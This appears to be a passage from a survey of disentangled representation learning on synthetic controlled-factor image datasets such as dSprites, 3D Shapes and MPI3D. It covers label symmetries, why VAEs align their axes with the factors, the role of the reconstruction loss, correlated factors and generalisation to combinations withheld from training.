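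SVG-World consists of drawn scenes with several people and animals, each in two visual styles, which makes it possible to train a probe on one style and test it on the other. With DINOv3, the probe's predicted positions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 across styles, compared with 0.10 for an untrained copy of the model. With CLIP, the figures were 0.34 and 0.31, so training had added very little position information that carried over between styles.

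A low reverse $R^2$ isn't necessarily a flaw in a network. It is useful for a general-purpose network to represent much more than a few chosen factors, and a factor that follows a curved path through the activations scores low even if the network encodes it accurately. Probes can also fail on a linear representation when the network encodes many concepts in overlapping directions.

### Moving concepts between synthetic datasets

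A model that has learned "square" as a general concept should recognise squares drawn in another way. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) tests this with a VAE that divides a scene into objects and represents each concept, such as shape, colour or size, in a separate part of its latent code. Concept labels for a small fraction of the images guide the training. The main dataset, CLEVR, contains rendered scenes with up to ten simple objects.

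Some concepts needed far more labels than others. With labels for 1% of the CLEVR images (700 of 70,000), the model got 88.1% of sizes and 71.4% of shapes right but only 21.8% of colours. With labels for 15% of the images, accuracy on colour rose to 78.7%.

They then moved models between datasets, first without further training and then with *fine-tuning*, in which the whole model continues to train on the new images. Between dSprites and 3D Shapes, transfer without further training failed in both directions. After fine-tuning, a model first trained on dSprites reached about 99% accuracy on shape in 3D Shapes. This is limited evidence that the model learned a general concept of shape. A network trained on 3D Shapes from scratch might do equally well, and without that comparison, the result doesn't show how much training on dSprites contributed.

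The direction of transfer mattered more between CLEVR and CLEVR-Tex, a version with textured surfaces. A fine-tuned model transferred from plain to textured scenes reached 91% on shape and 98.5% on size, but 22% on colour. A model transferred the other way reached about 90% on every concept. Presumably, a model can identify the colour of a plain object from almost any patch of its surface, but this shortcut fails when the surface has a pattern. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that varied textures are necessary for learning robust surface concepts. The asymmetry is large, but one pair of datasets is weak evidence that varied textures are necessary.

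Training first on more visually detailed images didn't always help a model transfer to another dataset. A model trained on ordinary CLEVR performed very poorly when moved to a flat, two-dimensional version, while a model trained on the flat version adapted to the three-dimensional scenes after fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that the model trained on ordinary CLEVR relied on cues such as shading, which the flat images lack.

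### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder converts the activations $x$ of a trained network into a much longer list of features, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$, and then rebuilds the activations as $zD$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Each row of $D$ is a direction, which researchers hope will correspond to one concept.

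Controlled-factor images would be a natural test of that hope, but few such tests appear to have been published. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for image sequences and other series, includes a baseline named Sparse-AE. On Sprites, a dataset of animated game characters, Sparse-AE scored 0.69 in a test that swaps factors between sequences, compared with 0.64 for a VAE, 0.66 for a beta-VAE and 0.94 for the best method. This test compares ways to encode images, so it doesn't show how well a sparse autoencoder explains the activations of a separately trained network. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* offers a related hint, reporting that imposing sparsity on the code itself often works less well than the paper's alternative, which restricts how factors and observations depend on each other.

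The closest test with a known answer uses synthetic vectors instead of images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) added together points from 48 known geometric objects, such as circles, spheres and line segments, and trained sparse autoencoders with 512 features on the sums. A small, fixed group of features captured an object best when about four features could be active at once. With a higher limit, the object's representation was spread across many redundant features. They found a similar fragmentation in the language model Llama 3.1, where some features for the concept "year" responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

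Orientation in dSprites and hue in 3D Shapes are circular too, so a sparse autoencoder might divide them among features that each respond to a narrow range of angles or colours. Someone who inspected only one feature might see a detector for hearts tilted slightly to the left, and could easily miss that it belongs to a group that encodes orientation. Because dSprites records the orientation of each image, a researcher could plot every feature against all 40 orientations and see the whole group.

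## How much do scores depend on the way the images were drawn?

Some of the rotation angles labelled in dSprites can't be determined from the image. A square looks the same after every quarter turn and an ellipse after every half turn, so an image of a square fits four angles, an image of an ellipse fits two, and only an image of a heart fits just one.

Forty equally likely orientations have an entropy of about 5.3 bits. Symmetry removes 2 of those bits for a square, 1 for an ellipse and none for a heart, which averages to 1 bit. The image therefore contains about 81% of the information about orientation, and a perfect code could get at most 0.81 for this factor on MIG. With perfect scores on the other four factors, its average would still be 0.96, so the symmetries alone lower the average score very little.

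The estimate treats the matching squares as identical, which isn't quite true of the released images. Matthey and colleagues give the orientation as 40 values from 0 to 2π, with both ends included. If the values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 360/39 = 9.23 degrees apart. The first and last values point in the same direction, so each combination of shape, scale and position has two identical images with different orientation labels. This affects hearts as well as squares and produces 3 × 6 × 32 × 32 = 18,432 pairs of identical images.

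A quarter turn, however, equals 9.75 steps, so it falls between two values. A square's nearest match is ten steps away, at 92.3 degrees, which is 2.3 degrees off. If the square is 16 pixels wide, that difference moves its corners by less than half a pixel, so the two images can differ only in a few pixels along the edges. An ellipse's nearest match is 4.6 degrees off.

Matthey and colleagues say that they chose the values so that no two images would have the same pixels. But if the orientation range includes both ends, the first and last orientations produce identical images. The squares that nearly match may differ by a few pixels, but that gives little help to a model that produces blurry reconstructions.

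Researchers have repaired the labels in two ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, kept only the orientations between 0 and 90 degrees, which leaves ten values and 184,320 images. Each remaining orientation label then corresponds to a visible difference. However, the heart now appears in only a quarter of its full rotation, and orientation is no longer circular, so the reduced dataset can't test whether a model represents a circular factor. Orientation also remained difficult. The best version of their method had a mean squared error (multiplied by 100) of 2.01 on orientation, compared with 0.59 on size and 0.02 on each position coordinate.

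The alternative is to keep all the images and merge the labels. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees the same orientation label. This merging is only approximate when the steps are 9.23 degrees, because 90 is not a multiple of 9.23. It also makes orientation depend on shape, because a heart can have any label around the circle and a square only those in the first quarter, so the dataset is no longer a full grid. This mattered little for Scimeca and colleagues, who sorted the angles into three broad classes.

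dSprites remains hard even without its symmetries. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) used a version restricted to a quarter of the orientations. Its method starts from a code that should already contain the factors as a linear mixture, then rotates it until each latent dimension affects as few parts of the observation as possible. The method recovered the factors of 3D Shapes almost perfectly. On the restricted dSprites it beat beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, but the starting code was only partly a linear mixture of the factors, which limited the result.

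### Hue, size and the geometry of an image

Factors that an image shows clearly can still differ in how strongly they affect it, and the difference can change from one part of a dataset to another. Gupta and colleagues worked this out for a coloured object on a black background. They measure a factor's effect by the distance between the images before and after a small step in that factor. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

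A change of hue alters every pixel inside the object, so the sum grows with the object's area. A change of size alters only a thin band at the edge, so the sum grows with the perimeter. After taking the square root, the effects of hue and size for an object of size $s$ are

$$c_{\text{hue}} \propto s, \qquad c_{\text{size}} \propto \sqrt{s}, \qquad \frac{c_{\text{hue}}}{c_{\text{size}}} \propto \sqrt{s}$$

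For example, a square 10 pixels wide has an area of 100 pixels and a perimeter of 40. A square 20 pixels wide has an area of 400 and a perimeter of 80. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of hue (from √100 to √400) but multiplies the effect of size by only 1.41 (from √40 to √80).

On rendered images, Gupta and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.56 for size instead of 0.5, so doubling an object's size multiplied the effect of a size step by about 1.47. The exponent depends on how the renderer draws edges. A soft edge of fixed width gives 0.5. If the soft edge widens in proportion to the object, the exponent is 0 and a size step has the same effect on small and large objects. Hard edges like those in dSprites have no well-defined rate of change, because each pixel either flips or stays the same.

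This geometry matters because some proofs that a model must recover the true factors assume *local isometry*, meaning that equal steps in any factor change the image by equal amounts, once the units are fixed. Gupta and colleagues prove that respacing the hue values and the size values separately cannot make their images meet this assumption, because a hue step always changes a large object more than a small one. The effect of one factor on the image can therefore depend on the value of another, even when a full grid makes the factors statistically independent.

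Existing datasets were too coarse to measure these rates. 3D Shapes has only 80 images when everything but object hue and size is held fixed. Gupta and colleagues therefore made FactoShapes, a program that draws 64 × 64 colour images with hue, size and position taken from continuous ranges. For their main experiments, they drew 100,000 images that varied only in hue and size, with the largest object twice the size of the smallest.

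They also proposed FactoMap, a method for such data. It places 800 prototype images on a 40 × 20 lattice and matches each training image to the most similar prototype. It then moves that prototype and its lattice neighbours towards the image. The researcher chooses the shape of the lattice. On a flat grid, neither direction forms a loop, while a cylinder joins the hue direction into a ring of constant length. A cone also makes the ring longer for larger objects, as the geometry requires.

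The cone gave the best scores. The cylinder correctly treats hue as circular but has the wrong proportions, and it did worse than the flat grid, with 0.545 against 0.680 on InfoM (the modularity part of InfoMEC). FactoMap doesn't discover the circular structure, and Gupta and colleagues have tried it with only two factors at a time. Even the cone is an approximation, because fully saturated hues differ in brightness, which means the effects of hue and size are not exactly at right angles.

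### A missing factor behind a good average

An average score can hide a missing factor, as it did for one of the beta-VAEs that Gupta and colleagues trained for comparison. On the full dSprites dataset, their selected model ($\beta = 10$) scored 0.78 on InfoM and 0.87 on InfoC, the compactness score. They then scored the same model on subsets in which only two factors varied. When size and orientation varied, only one latent dimension was active, and it encoded size but not orientation. InfoC could not be calculated because its formula divides by zero when one dimension is active.

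InfoE, the explicitness score, was much lower for the pairs that included orientation:

| Factors that vary | Images in the subset | InfoE |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | 1,024 | 0.996 |
| Size and shape | 18 | 0.990 |
| Size and orientation | 240 | 0.506 |
| Orientation and shape | 120 | 0.625 |

InfoE is an average over the factors, so if the code predicts size about as well in the third row as in the second, orientation contributes almost nothing to the 0.506.

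InfoM and InfoC can miss such a loss because they depend on how information is divided, not on how much there is. If one latent dimension accounts for 2% of orientation's entropy and the others for none, InfoC counts orientation as perfectly compact, because all the information about it is in one dimension. InfoE was only 0.59 on the full dataset, so a researcher who looked at all three scores would have had a warning, but couldn't have told from them which factor was missing.

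The pairwise results are rough because the subsets are small. On these subsets, dimensions that were inactive on the full dataset appeared to hold up to 96% of the information about size, compared with at most 20% on the full dataset. Gupta and colleagues therefore rely only on the overall pattern.

They suspect that orientation is missing because the square and the ellipse have rotational symmetry, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that turning a sprite changes few pixels. Orientation was the last factor to appear in the 2018 capacity experiment. Training the same model on hearts alone would help separate the two explanations, since a heart has no rotational symmetry. If orientation were still missing, symmetry could not be the main cause.

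The beta-VAE trained on FactoShapes is a less clear case of failure. It scored about 0.97 on InfoM but divided hue between two latent dimensions, which accounted for 67% and 58% of hue's entropy, compared with 89% for FactoMap's ring coordinate. Moving the VAE's main hue dimension from one end to the other took images from green-cyan to red-magenta, through yellow for some starting images and blue for others, but never through all the colours. Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure to recover hue. As with the sine-and-cosine code for orientation, whether it is one depends on the definition of disentanglement, because a single number can't follow a full circle without a break.

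### Why VAEs line up with the factors

The way the images are drawn also affects which axes a VAE learns. In 2018, Burgess and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown why the latent dimensions of beta-VAE line up with factors that people would name. The impossibility theorem implies that, without labels or related images, some bias in the model or the data must produce this alignment. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to the noise that the encoder adds.

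PCA finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Rolínek and colleagues argue that a VAE does something similar locally, around each image. The encoder adds noise to each latent dimension independently, so the training loss is lower when different dimensions change the image in directions at right angles to each other.

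An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that one unit of position changes the image by a distance of 4 and one unit of size changes it by 1, in perpendicular directions. If the code is aligned with the factors, its two dimensions have effects of 4 and 1. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each dimension mixes the factors and has an effect of $\sqrt{(16 + 1)/2} = 2.92$. A dimension with a strong effect needs low noise, or the reconstruction suffers, and the KL penalty charges for low noise. When the model chooses the best noise levels, and the noise is small, the charge for each image is a constant plus the sum of the logarithms of the effects:

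$$\text{aligned: } \ln 4 + \ln 1 = 1.39 \qquad\qquad \text{rotated: } \ln 2.92 + \ln 2.92 = 2.14$$

The rotated code requires 0.75 nats more, although it loses no information and reconstructs the images equally well. If both factors had an effect of 4, each code would require 2.77 nats and the noise would not favor either. The bias therefore helps when the factors change the image in perpendicular directions and by different amounts, and both conditions depend on how the images were drawn.

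In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved that, under a simplified objective, a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder aligns its dimensions with the principal components. The theorem is only a guide to how ordinary nonlinear VAEs behave. A nonlinear decoder can respond to variation among neighbouring images even if that variation contributes little to the whole dataset. This suggests that a small, well-chosen change to each image could rotate the axes of the code without altering the factors.

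### Altered images with the same factors

Zietlow and colleagues tested this prediction on dSprites and 3D Shapes. They trained beta-VAEs from several random starts and picked the most and the least disentangled. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, which it computed from the image's factor values. The pattern had to make the images easier to rebuild from the entangled model's code and harder from the disentangled model's code. It could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3D Shapes. They then trained new models on the altered images, with ten random seeds each.

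The altered datasets still contain every combination of the same factors. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues also added random noise with the same maximum strength. The table shows the average MIG.

| Method | dSprites: original | dSprites: altered | dSprites: noise | 3D Shapes: original | 3D Shapes: altered | 3D Shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
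| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| beta-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

SlowVAE learns from sequences and assumes that few factors change much from one image to the next. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) also learns from sequences, but it learns to tell real sequences from shuffled ones and, unlike a VAE, doesn't reconstruct the images.

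The results on 3D Shapes support the explanation well. All four VAEs lost more than half their score on the altered images, while random noise of the same strength did not lower their scores. beta-VAE fell nearly to the 0.06 that a plain autoencoder scored on the original images. PCL's score hardly changed, so the altered images still contained the information needed to separate the factors. SlowVAE's drop suggests that access to sequences does not by itself explain PCL's stable score.

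The dSprites results are weaker evidence, because noise alone lowered most of the VAE scores. FactorVAE scored lower with noise than with the designed pattern. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images vary little, so noise can hide factors that change few pixels, such as orientation.

Zietlow and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths for each VAE method on 3D Shapes, and the scores stayed low at most of them. Much stronger penalties raised the scores somewhat, but mainly once the models had begun to leave out some factors entirely.

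The experiment shows that VAEs depend on a feature of the images that the list of factors doesn't capture. The researchers designed the pattern to work against VAEs, so we can't infer from this experiment how often other datasets lack that feature.

### Pixel distance and the reconstruction loss

The noise explains why a VAE learns particular axes, but not which images it places near each other. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, argue that the reconstruction loss largely determines this. They build on Burgess and colleagues' explanation that a VAE places images with similar pixels side by side, and they treat the loss between two images in the dataset, usually the mean squared difference of their pixels, as the distance the VAE uses.

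In drawings like those in dSprites, pixel distance tends to follow the factor values. If a square 8 pixels wide moves sideways by 1 pixel, 8 pixels switch on and 8 switch off, so 16 change. A move of 2 pixels changes 32 and a move of 4 changes 64, so pixel distance puts these positions in the correct order. Moves of 8 pixels or more all change 128 pixels, because the old and new squares no longer overlap.

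Michlo and colleagues built a dataset, XYSquares, in which such overlaps never occur. Each image shows a red, a green and a blue square, all 8 pixels wide, on a 64 × 64 background. The squares move in steps of 8 pixels, so each has 8 horizontal and 8 vertical positions, and the full grid contains $8^6 = 262{,}144$ images. A person would find the six factors obvious, but a loss that compares images pixel by pixel gives the same distance whether a square moves to the next cell or across the whole image. The distance is also the same for horizontal, vertical and diagonal moves, so the rows and columns cannot be recovered from the distances.

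beta-VAE scored extremely poorly on XYSquares in both MIG and DCI disentanglement, even after a search over settings. So did Ada-GVAE, despite its training on pairs of images. Michlo and colleagues then reduced the step from 8 pixels to 1 while keeping eight values per factor and the same number of images. They trained each model five times at each spacing. Scores rose as the steps shrank and more positions overlapped. This agrees with the 2016 finding that disentanglement fell when researchers thinned out the factor values.

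They also left the original images alone and changed the loss. The new loss adds a comparison of blurred images to the usual comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, \hat x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x, \hat x) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\left(\text{blur}(x), \text{blur}(\hat x)\right)$$

The blur replaces each pixel with the average over a 63 × 63 area, so squares on opposite sides of the image still overlap, and nearby squares overlap more. Averaging makes the differences very small, so Michlo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $63^2 = 3{,}969$. Both models then scored much higher, although neither the images nor the labels had changed. This is good evidence that the mismatch between loss and factors caused the failure. But the researchers chose the blur knowing that position mattered, so they brought human knowledge of the factors into a method that is supposed to work without it.

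Pixel distance alone can't explain disentanglement, because rotating a code doesn't change the distances between its points. A code whose axes match the factors therefore fits the pixel distances no better than a rotated one. The noise argument explains part of the difference, but it works less well for factors of equal strength. In dSprites, the average pixel distance between two images that differ only in horizontal position is 0.058, and for vertical position it is 0.057. Noise should therefore do almost nothing to make a VAE separate the two, yet VAEs often separate them. Something else must cause this, perhaps the square area over which the positions are spread.

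Michlo and colleagues call disentanglement in VAEs largely accidental and say the usual focus on the KL penalty is misplaced. This is somewhat overstated, since they also explain that the penalty makes the codes overlap, and without that overlap pixel distance would have little influence.

Models that don't reconstruct images can depend in other ways on how the images were drawn. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours to dSprites and trained classifiers on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct answer equally well. On test images where these cues disagreed, classifiers with three different architectures relied mostly on colour. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to colour being a simple cue. DSReg, a method by Zheng and colleagues, requires that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables. Raw pixels from dSprites might not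 meet this condition, because horizontal and vertical position can each alter nearly every pixel that a sprite can reach.

### Could natural images have the same regularities?

The bias of VAEs is useful outside the benchmarks if natural images vary in the same convenient way. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether natural images do. Michlo and colleagues are more pessimistic and cite the poor performance of VAEs on real-world data, though that could have other causes, such as a larger number of factors.

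When a plain cup slides across a table, a longer slide usually changes more pixels, as in dSprites. But if a striped shirt moves sideways by the width of one stripe, nearly all its pixels change, while if it moves by two stripes, most of them match again. Pixel distance would put the shirt's positions in the wrong order. A change in the light can alter every pixel of a photograph, whereas a change of facial expression alters few, so a VAE might encode the light precisely and ignore the expression.

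A test would need camera images whose factors vary in small, recorded steps. MPI3D is suitable because its two rendered versions and its camera version share the same factors, two of which have 40 values each. For each version, a researcher could measure how the pixels change with a small step in each factor, then check whether the changes are at right angles, whether they differ in strength and whether larger steps produce larger distances between images. The researcher could then train the same VAEs on all three versions. If these regularities and the scores both held up in the camera images, they could not be artefacts of drawing. If both weakened, the scores on simple renderings would depend heavily on how the images were made. If the scores fell but the regularities stayed the same, the regularities would not fully explain the scores.

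Researchers could also repeat the altered-image experiment on 3D Shapes, replacing the pattern designed to defeat VAEs with shadows, surface textures or reflections of similar strength. Random noise did not lower the scores there, but these natural disturbances have structure and often depend on the factors, as when a shadow moves with its object. If they lowered the scores as much as the designed pattern did, VAEs would probably lose their advantage on ordinary photographs.

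## What happens when factors are correlated or combinations are missing?

In dSprites, a large heart appears on the left exactly as often as on the right. Real image collections are rarely this balanced, since tall people tend to have long feet, cows usually stand on grass, and most bananas are yellow. Many combinations also never appear, because each new factor multiplies the number of possible combinations. Ten factors with ten values each allow ten billion. Researchers can imitate correlations and missing combinations with a controlled-factor dataset by choosing which images to train on, and still use the recorded factor values to check what the model has learned.

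### Why correlation favours an entangled code

Suppose a dataset has two sizes and two positions, and large objects are mostly on the right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 5% |
| Large | 5% | 45% |

A single latent dimension with two values could represent "small and on the left" and "large and on the right". It would describe 90% of the images correctly, compared with 50% in a full grid, where each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the images. Once the size is known, position adds only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit in a full grid. A beta-VAE's loss penalizes information in the latent code, so giving position its own dimension improves the loss less than it would in a full grid.

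Correlation can favour entanglement even if the code keeps all the information. If two normally distributed factors have a correlation of 0.9, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, and the sum carries 95% of the variance. The VAE's penalty compares the code with a reference distribution whose dimensions are independent. Over the whole dataset, a code with one factor per dimension differs from that reference by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.83$ nats, while a suitably scaled sum-and-difference code matches it exactly.

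*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves in general that a model that reproduces the distribution of the images exactly must be entangled if the factors are dependent but the dimensions of its reference distribution are independent. By contrast, when the factors are independent, as in the 2019 impossibility theorem, a disentangled code is one of infinitely many best solutions. The 2020 proof assumes a smooth, invertible relation between the factors and the code, and it leaves open whether other biases in a VAE could still favor a disentangled code.

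### Correlations imposed on controlled datasets

To find out, Träuble and colleagues trained VAEs on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew each combination with probability

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. At $\sigma = 0.2$, combining the lowest value of one factor with the highest value of the other is about four millionths as likely as combining two equal values. At $\sigma = 0.7$, it is 36% as likely.

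They trained the six VAE methods from the 2019 study with six settings per method and five seeds per setting, giving 180 models for each combination of dataset and correlation strength and 2,880 in total. For each pair of factors, they calculated how hard the two were to separate in the code. The table shows the average for the correlated pair, and higher values mean more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.4$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | No correlation | Median of the other pairs |
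|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Stronger correlation increased entanglement on all three datasets, but the effect was large only on 3D Shapes. On the other two, the VAEs separated the factors less well to begin with, so there was less separation for correlation to reduce.

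Of the 180 models trained on 3D Shapes with the strongest correlation between size and orientation, the one with the best DCI disentanglement score had learned something like the sum-and-difference code. One latent dimension followed the line along which the two factors rose together, and another encoded departures from that line. The model had separated the remaining factors well. Träuble and colleagues warn that averaging scores over all factors can hide this kind of entanglement.

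The same model could still rebuild images of large objects at small angles, a combination that had almost no chance of appearing in training. The codes for these images extended the grid formed by the training codes, so a model can handle some new combinations without being disentangled. Entanglement matters when one of the factors is a sensitive attribute, because a prediction of the other factor from the code can then depend on the sensitive one. The researchers' unfairness score rose as the correlation grew stronger.

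A few labels removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two entangled dimensions, fitted a linear regression from those dimensions to the two true factors, and replaced the dimensions with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, about 0.02% of 3D Shapes, entanglement at $\sigma = 0.2$ fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Ten thousand labels lowered it only to 0.15, still about twice the level of the other pairs. At $\sigma = 0.4$, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10. This linear correction can fail if the entanglement involves more than two dimensions or if a factor has no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better and often gave a perfect DCI disentanglement score.

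Even with labels, codes for correlated factors can't be both accurate and independent. In the two-by-two example, size and position share 0.53 bits of information, so accurate codes for them must share at least as much. A training objective that requires independent codes can be met only by making one of them less accurate. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) makes this point about fully labelled data and proposes *conditional* independence instead. For instance, among images of the same size, the size code should share no information with the position code.

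### Requiring combinations to be possible, not equally frequent

For learning without labels, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, also replace independence with a weaker condition. The *support* of a distribution is the set of values that have a probability above zero. It is factorised if every combination of individually possible values is also possible:

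$$\mathcal{S}(p(z)) = \mathcal{S}(p(z_1)) \times \mathcal{S}(p(z_2)) \times \dots \times \mathcal{S}(p(z_k))$$

The two-by-two table meets this condition because it has no empty cells. A cow on sand is likewise unusual but possible. The condition doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs, so a code can satisfy it without removing the correlation between the factors.

The method, called HFS, adds a penalty for combinations that are missing from the code. For two latent dimensions, it pairs every value found in one with every value found in the other, within a batch of encoded images $Z$. It measures the distance $d$ from each of these points to the nearest actual code and keeps the largest distance. The penalty adds up the results for all pairs of dimensions:

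$$\hat d(Z) = \sum_{i<j}\; \max_{z \in Z_i \times Z_j}\; \min_{z' \in Z_{ij}} d(z, z')$$

Here $Z_i$ is the set of values in dimension $i$, and $Z_{ij}$ is the set of value pairs that actually occur. Roth and colleagues consider only pairs because no dataset of realistic size could contain every combination of many factors. Without a reconstruction loss, the model could avoid the penalty by giving every image the same code.

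In the two-by-two example, let each factor take the value 0 or 1. A code with one factor per dimension has all four combinations, so its penalty is 0 even though two of them are rare. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives each dimension three values, but only four of the nine possible combinations occur. Each missing combination is 0.71 from the nearest code, so the rotated code's penalty is 0.71, which favours the disentangled code.

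The rotated code gets the lower penalty instead if small objects never appear on the right and large ones never appear on the left. The disentangled code then lacks two of its four combinations and has a penalty of 1, while the rotated code varies in only one dimension and has a penalty of 0. HFS therefore depends on rare combinations appearing in the training batches.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on versions of the same three datasets that correlated one, two or three pairs of factors, or one factor with all the others. The table shows median DCI disentanglement on test images with uncorrelated factors.

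| Correlations in training | 3D Shapes: beta-VAE | 3D Shapes: with HFS | dSprites: beta-VAE | dSprites: with HFS | MPI3D: beta-VAE | MPI3D: with HFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.912 | 0.322 | 0.499 | 0.256 | 0.328 |
| One pair | 0.716 | 0.809 | 0.095 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.284 |
| Two pairs | 0.556 | 0.676 | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| Three pairs | 0.371 | 0.479 | – | – | 0.116 | 0.143 |
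| One factor with all others | 0.380 | 0.635 | 0.114 | 0.158 | 0.118 | 0.161 |

HFS raised the median in every case, but on dSprites, one correlated pair still reduced the score from 0.499 to 0.197 with HFS. Some of the benefit is also unrelated to correlation, since the gain on 3D Shapes was larger without any correlation (0.205) than with one correlated pair (0.093). These scores are averages over all factors, so they don't measure how well the models separated the correlated ones.

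The correlations between pairs were very strong ($\sigma = 0.1$). Combining the lowest value of one factor with the middle value of the other was about four millionths as likely as combining equal values. Such combinations were possible, but a training batch would almost never contain one.

Roth and colleagues also found that HFS made the codes more useful for predicting the factors from few labels. On 3D Shapes without correlations, it improved the accuracy of boosted trees by 45% when labels were scarce and by 4% when they were plentiful. This fits the exception that Locatello and colleagues had found on the same dataset, where more disentangled codes did better with few labels.

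### Combinations withheld from training

Zhang and colleagues use the term *combination shift* for cases where every factor value appears in training but some combinations appear only in the test. For example, the training images might show squares on the left and hearts on both sides, but never a square on the right. If a model encodes shape and position separately, one might expect it to recognise and draw a square on the right.

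Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this expectation at three levels of difficulty:

| What training lacks | dSprites | 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| One small block of combinations | Ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and angles | Cylinders of one size and orientation, with floor, wall and object hues all in the upper half of the range |
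| All combinations of two factors' values | Squares in the right half of the image | Oblong objects with hues in the upper half |
| Some values of a factor altogether | Every shape in the right half | Every floor hue in the upper half |

The first test removed about 0.4% of the dSprites combinations and the second about a sixth. The third used new factor values, so it did not test recombination.

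They trained ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs with several penalty strengths, then tested how well the models reconstructed the missing images. Regardless of how disentangled they were, the models passed the first test and failed the other two. In the second test on dSprites, less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

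A model can pass the first test without combining factors, because the training set contains very similar images. Imperfect disentanglement could have caused the failures on the second test, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder that took the true factor values as input. This code was perfectly disentangled, but the decoder still failed to draw the missing squares. A code can identify a new combination without giving the decoder any information about how to draw it.

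Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found in *Lost in Latent Space* that the encoder can fail too. They trained models to change one property of an image to match a second image. Because the task specified which property to change, the models learned much cleaner codes than ordinary VAE training produces. The training data lacked squares on the right in dSprites, pill-shaped objects in half the hues in 3D Shapes, and cylinders at half the vertical arm positions in MPI3D.

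Typical models matched the factors almost perfectly on combinations in the training data, with alignment scores above 0.95. For missing combinations, they drew the wrong shape, usually with the correct position or colour. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the encoder placed images of missing combinations among the codes of training combinations. On MPI3D the shift was smaller, but the codes were more scattered. A model can therefore be disentangled on the training combinations but not on others, and a score computed only on training combinations would not show this.

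These failures seem to conflict with the success of the model that rebuilt large objects at small angles. One difference is that size and angle have a natural order, so a model can continue a learned trend. The combinations that the 2022 study withheld from dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D all involved shape, which has no such order. Montero and colleagues also conclude that success depends on both how the missing factors combine in the image and how many examples are missing. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports a similar error on 3D Shapes. Given a new pairing of colour and shape, the baseline models mostly got the colour right but often drew the shape paired with that colour in training.

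Models other than VAEs have the same problem. According to Montero and colleagues, the 17 learning approaches compared in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) had moderate success on some artificial datasets, including 3D Shapes, but did much worse on more realistic images and harder tests. Zhang and colleagues found that methods designed to make predictions ignore an irrelevant factor often helped only slightly. Their own method uses labels to learn transformations that change one factor of an image at a time, which can supply some of the missing combinations.

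### Disentanglement and emergent language

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, measured generalisation by predicting the factors instead of rebuilding the image. They compared beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE with an *emergent language* model, in which the encoder turns an image into a sequence of discrete symbols and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. The symbols have no fixed meaning at the start, and the two networks learn a shared use for them during training.

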